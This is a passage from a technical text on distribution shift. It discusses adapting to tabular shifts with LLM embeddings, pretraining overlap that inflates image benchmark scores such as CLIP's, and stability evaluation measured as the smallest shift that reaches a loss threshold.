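Under a Y|X shift, the training data may contain too little information about the new relation for any method to learn it. Even a few labels from the new place can then help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, combined such labels with the general knowledge in a language model:

1. Write each row of the table as text, in sentences such as "The age is 40".
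2. Use a language model with 7 billion parameters to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train a small neural network on the embeddings from one American state.
4. Continue training the small network on 32 labelled examples from another state.

They tested this on 7,650 pairs of states, with three prediction tasks from census data. They compared methods only on the pairs in which the best method led the second best by more than one percentage point. The next table gives the share of those pairs in which the embedding method came first.

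| Task | Without step 4 | With step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The extra labels helped most where the relation had changed most. On the insurance task, they improved performance by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairs, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550. Adding an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy gave a further 1.7 points in the hardest 500 and 1.4 points over all the pairs.

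Even the version without step 4 used 32 labelled examples from the new state as validation data to choose its settings, so its results don't show how well embeddings would work without any labels from the new place. With 64 labels available, using half for training and half for validation worked better on two of the three tasks than using all of them for validation. Some of the labelled examples that a benchmark reserves for tuning may therefore be more useful for training.

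All the shifts were between American states, which a language model's training text covers extensively. The gains may be smaller for places or organisations that the text barely covers.

### When a hidden environment is no longer new

Large pretrained models create a similar problem for image benchmarks. An environment held out during fine-tuning isn't new to a model that saw similar data in pretraining. This was already true to some extent in DomainBed, where ERM started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. On PACS, ERM reached 97.8% when photographs were the held-out environment, but only 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches.

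Training images collected from the web probably include cartoons and sketches as well as photographs. They may even include the test images, with captions that identify what they show. A model's high accuracy could then come from learning general features, from training on the same style of image, or from memorizing particular examples, and the benchmark score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP, the image-and-caption model, on filtered data to test whether its high benchmark scores depend on having seen similar images in training. In 2023 they removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success. In a 2024 study they removed whole styles, so that a model tested on drawings, for instance, had trained only on natural photographs.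 Much of CLIP's advantage then disappeared. Users still benefit from broad training data, whether or not a style is new to the model. But a high score on sketches doesn't show that the model would do well on a kind of image missing from its training data.

Test data collected after a model's pretraining ended would reduce the risk of memorisation. A fair comparison of training methods also has to start them all from the same network, as with the cropping results on Waterbirds.

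### Measuring stability without a shifted test set

Stability evaluation, which Blanchet and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the need for a fixed test set. It takes a trained model and asks how small a shift would raise its average loss to a threshold r:

stability = min over Q of distance(Q, P), subject to E_Q[loss] ≥ r

Stability evaluation finds the smallest shift that produces a given loss, so a higher value means that the model can withstand a larger shift. DRO instead fixes the size of the shift and finds the highest loss.

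The distance allows for two kinds of change. An example can move to new inputs x′, and its weight can change from 1 to w, at a total cost of

θ₁ · w · ‖x − x′‖² + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1)

The label stays fixed, and the weights must average 1. The setting θ₁ controls the penalty for changing the inputs, and θ₂ controls the penalty for changing the proportions of the data. If θ₁ is infinite, only the proportions can change, and if θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can.

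Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 examples wrong and the threshold is an error rate of 20%. If the method can only move examples, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is to push the 10 correctly classified examples nearest the decision boundary just across it. If it can only reweight examples, the smallest change is to double the weight of each of the 10 errors and reduce the weight of every other example to 8/9 of its original value. If it can do both, it finds the combination with the smallest total change.

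The solution also identifies the distribution the model is most sensitive to, which can help a developer decide what data to collect or which features to reconsider. Blanchet and colleagues applied the method to predictions of income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19, and used it to compare models and features. For a neural network, the search for the most damaging inputs may miss the best solution, as in Wasserstein DRO. The smallest shift it finds may then be larger than the true minimum, which would make the model look more stable than it is.

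The result also depends on which changes count as small. In the worked example, always guessing zero gives an error of 2. With the threshold set at that error, and with moves in S and V counting equally toward the distance, the ERM predictor reaches the threshold at a distance of 1 and the stable predictor S at only 0.17. ERM also ranks as more stable if only reweighting is allowed, with distances of 0.81 and 0.15. But if only V can move, as when k changes, ERM reaches the threshold at a distance of 2 and the stable predictor never does.
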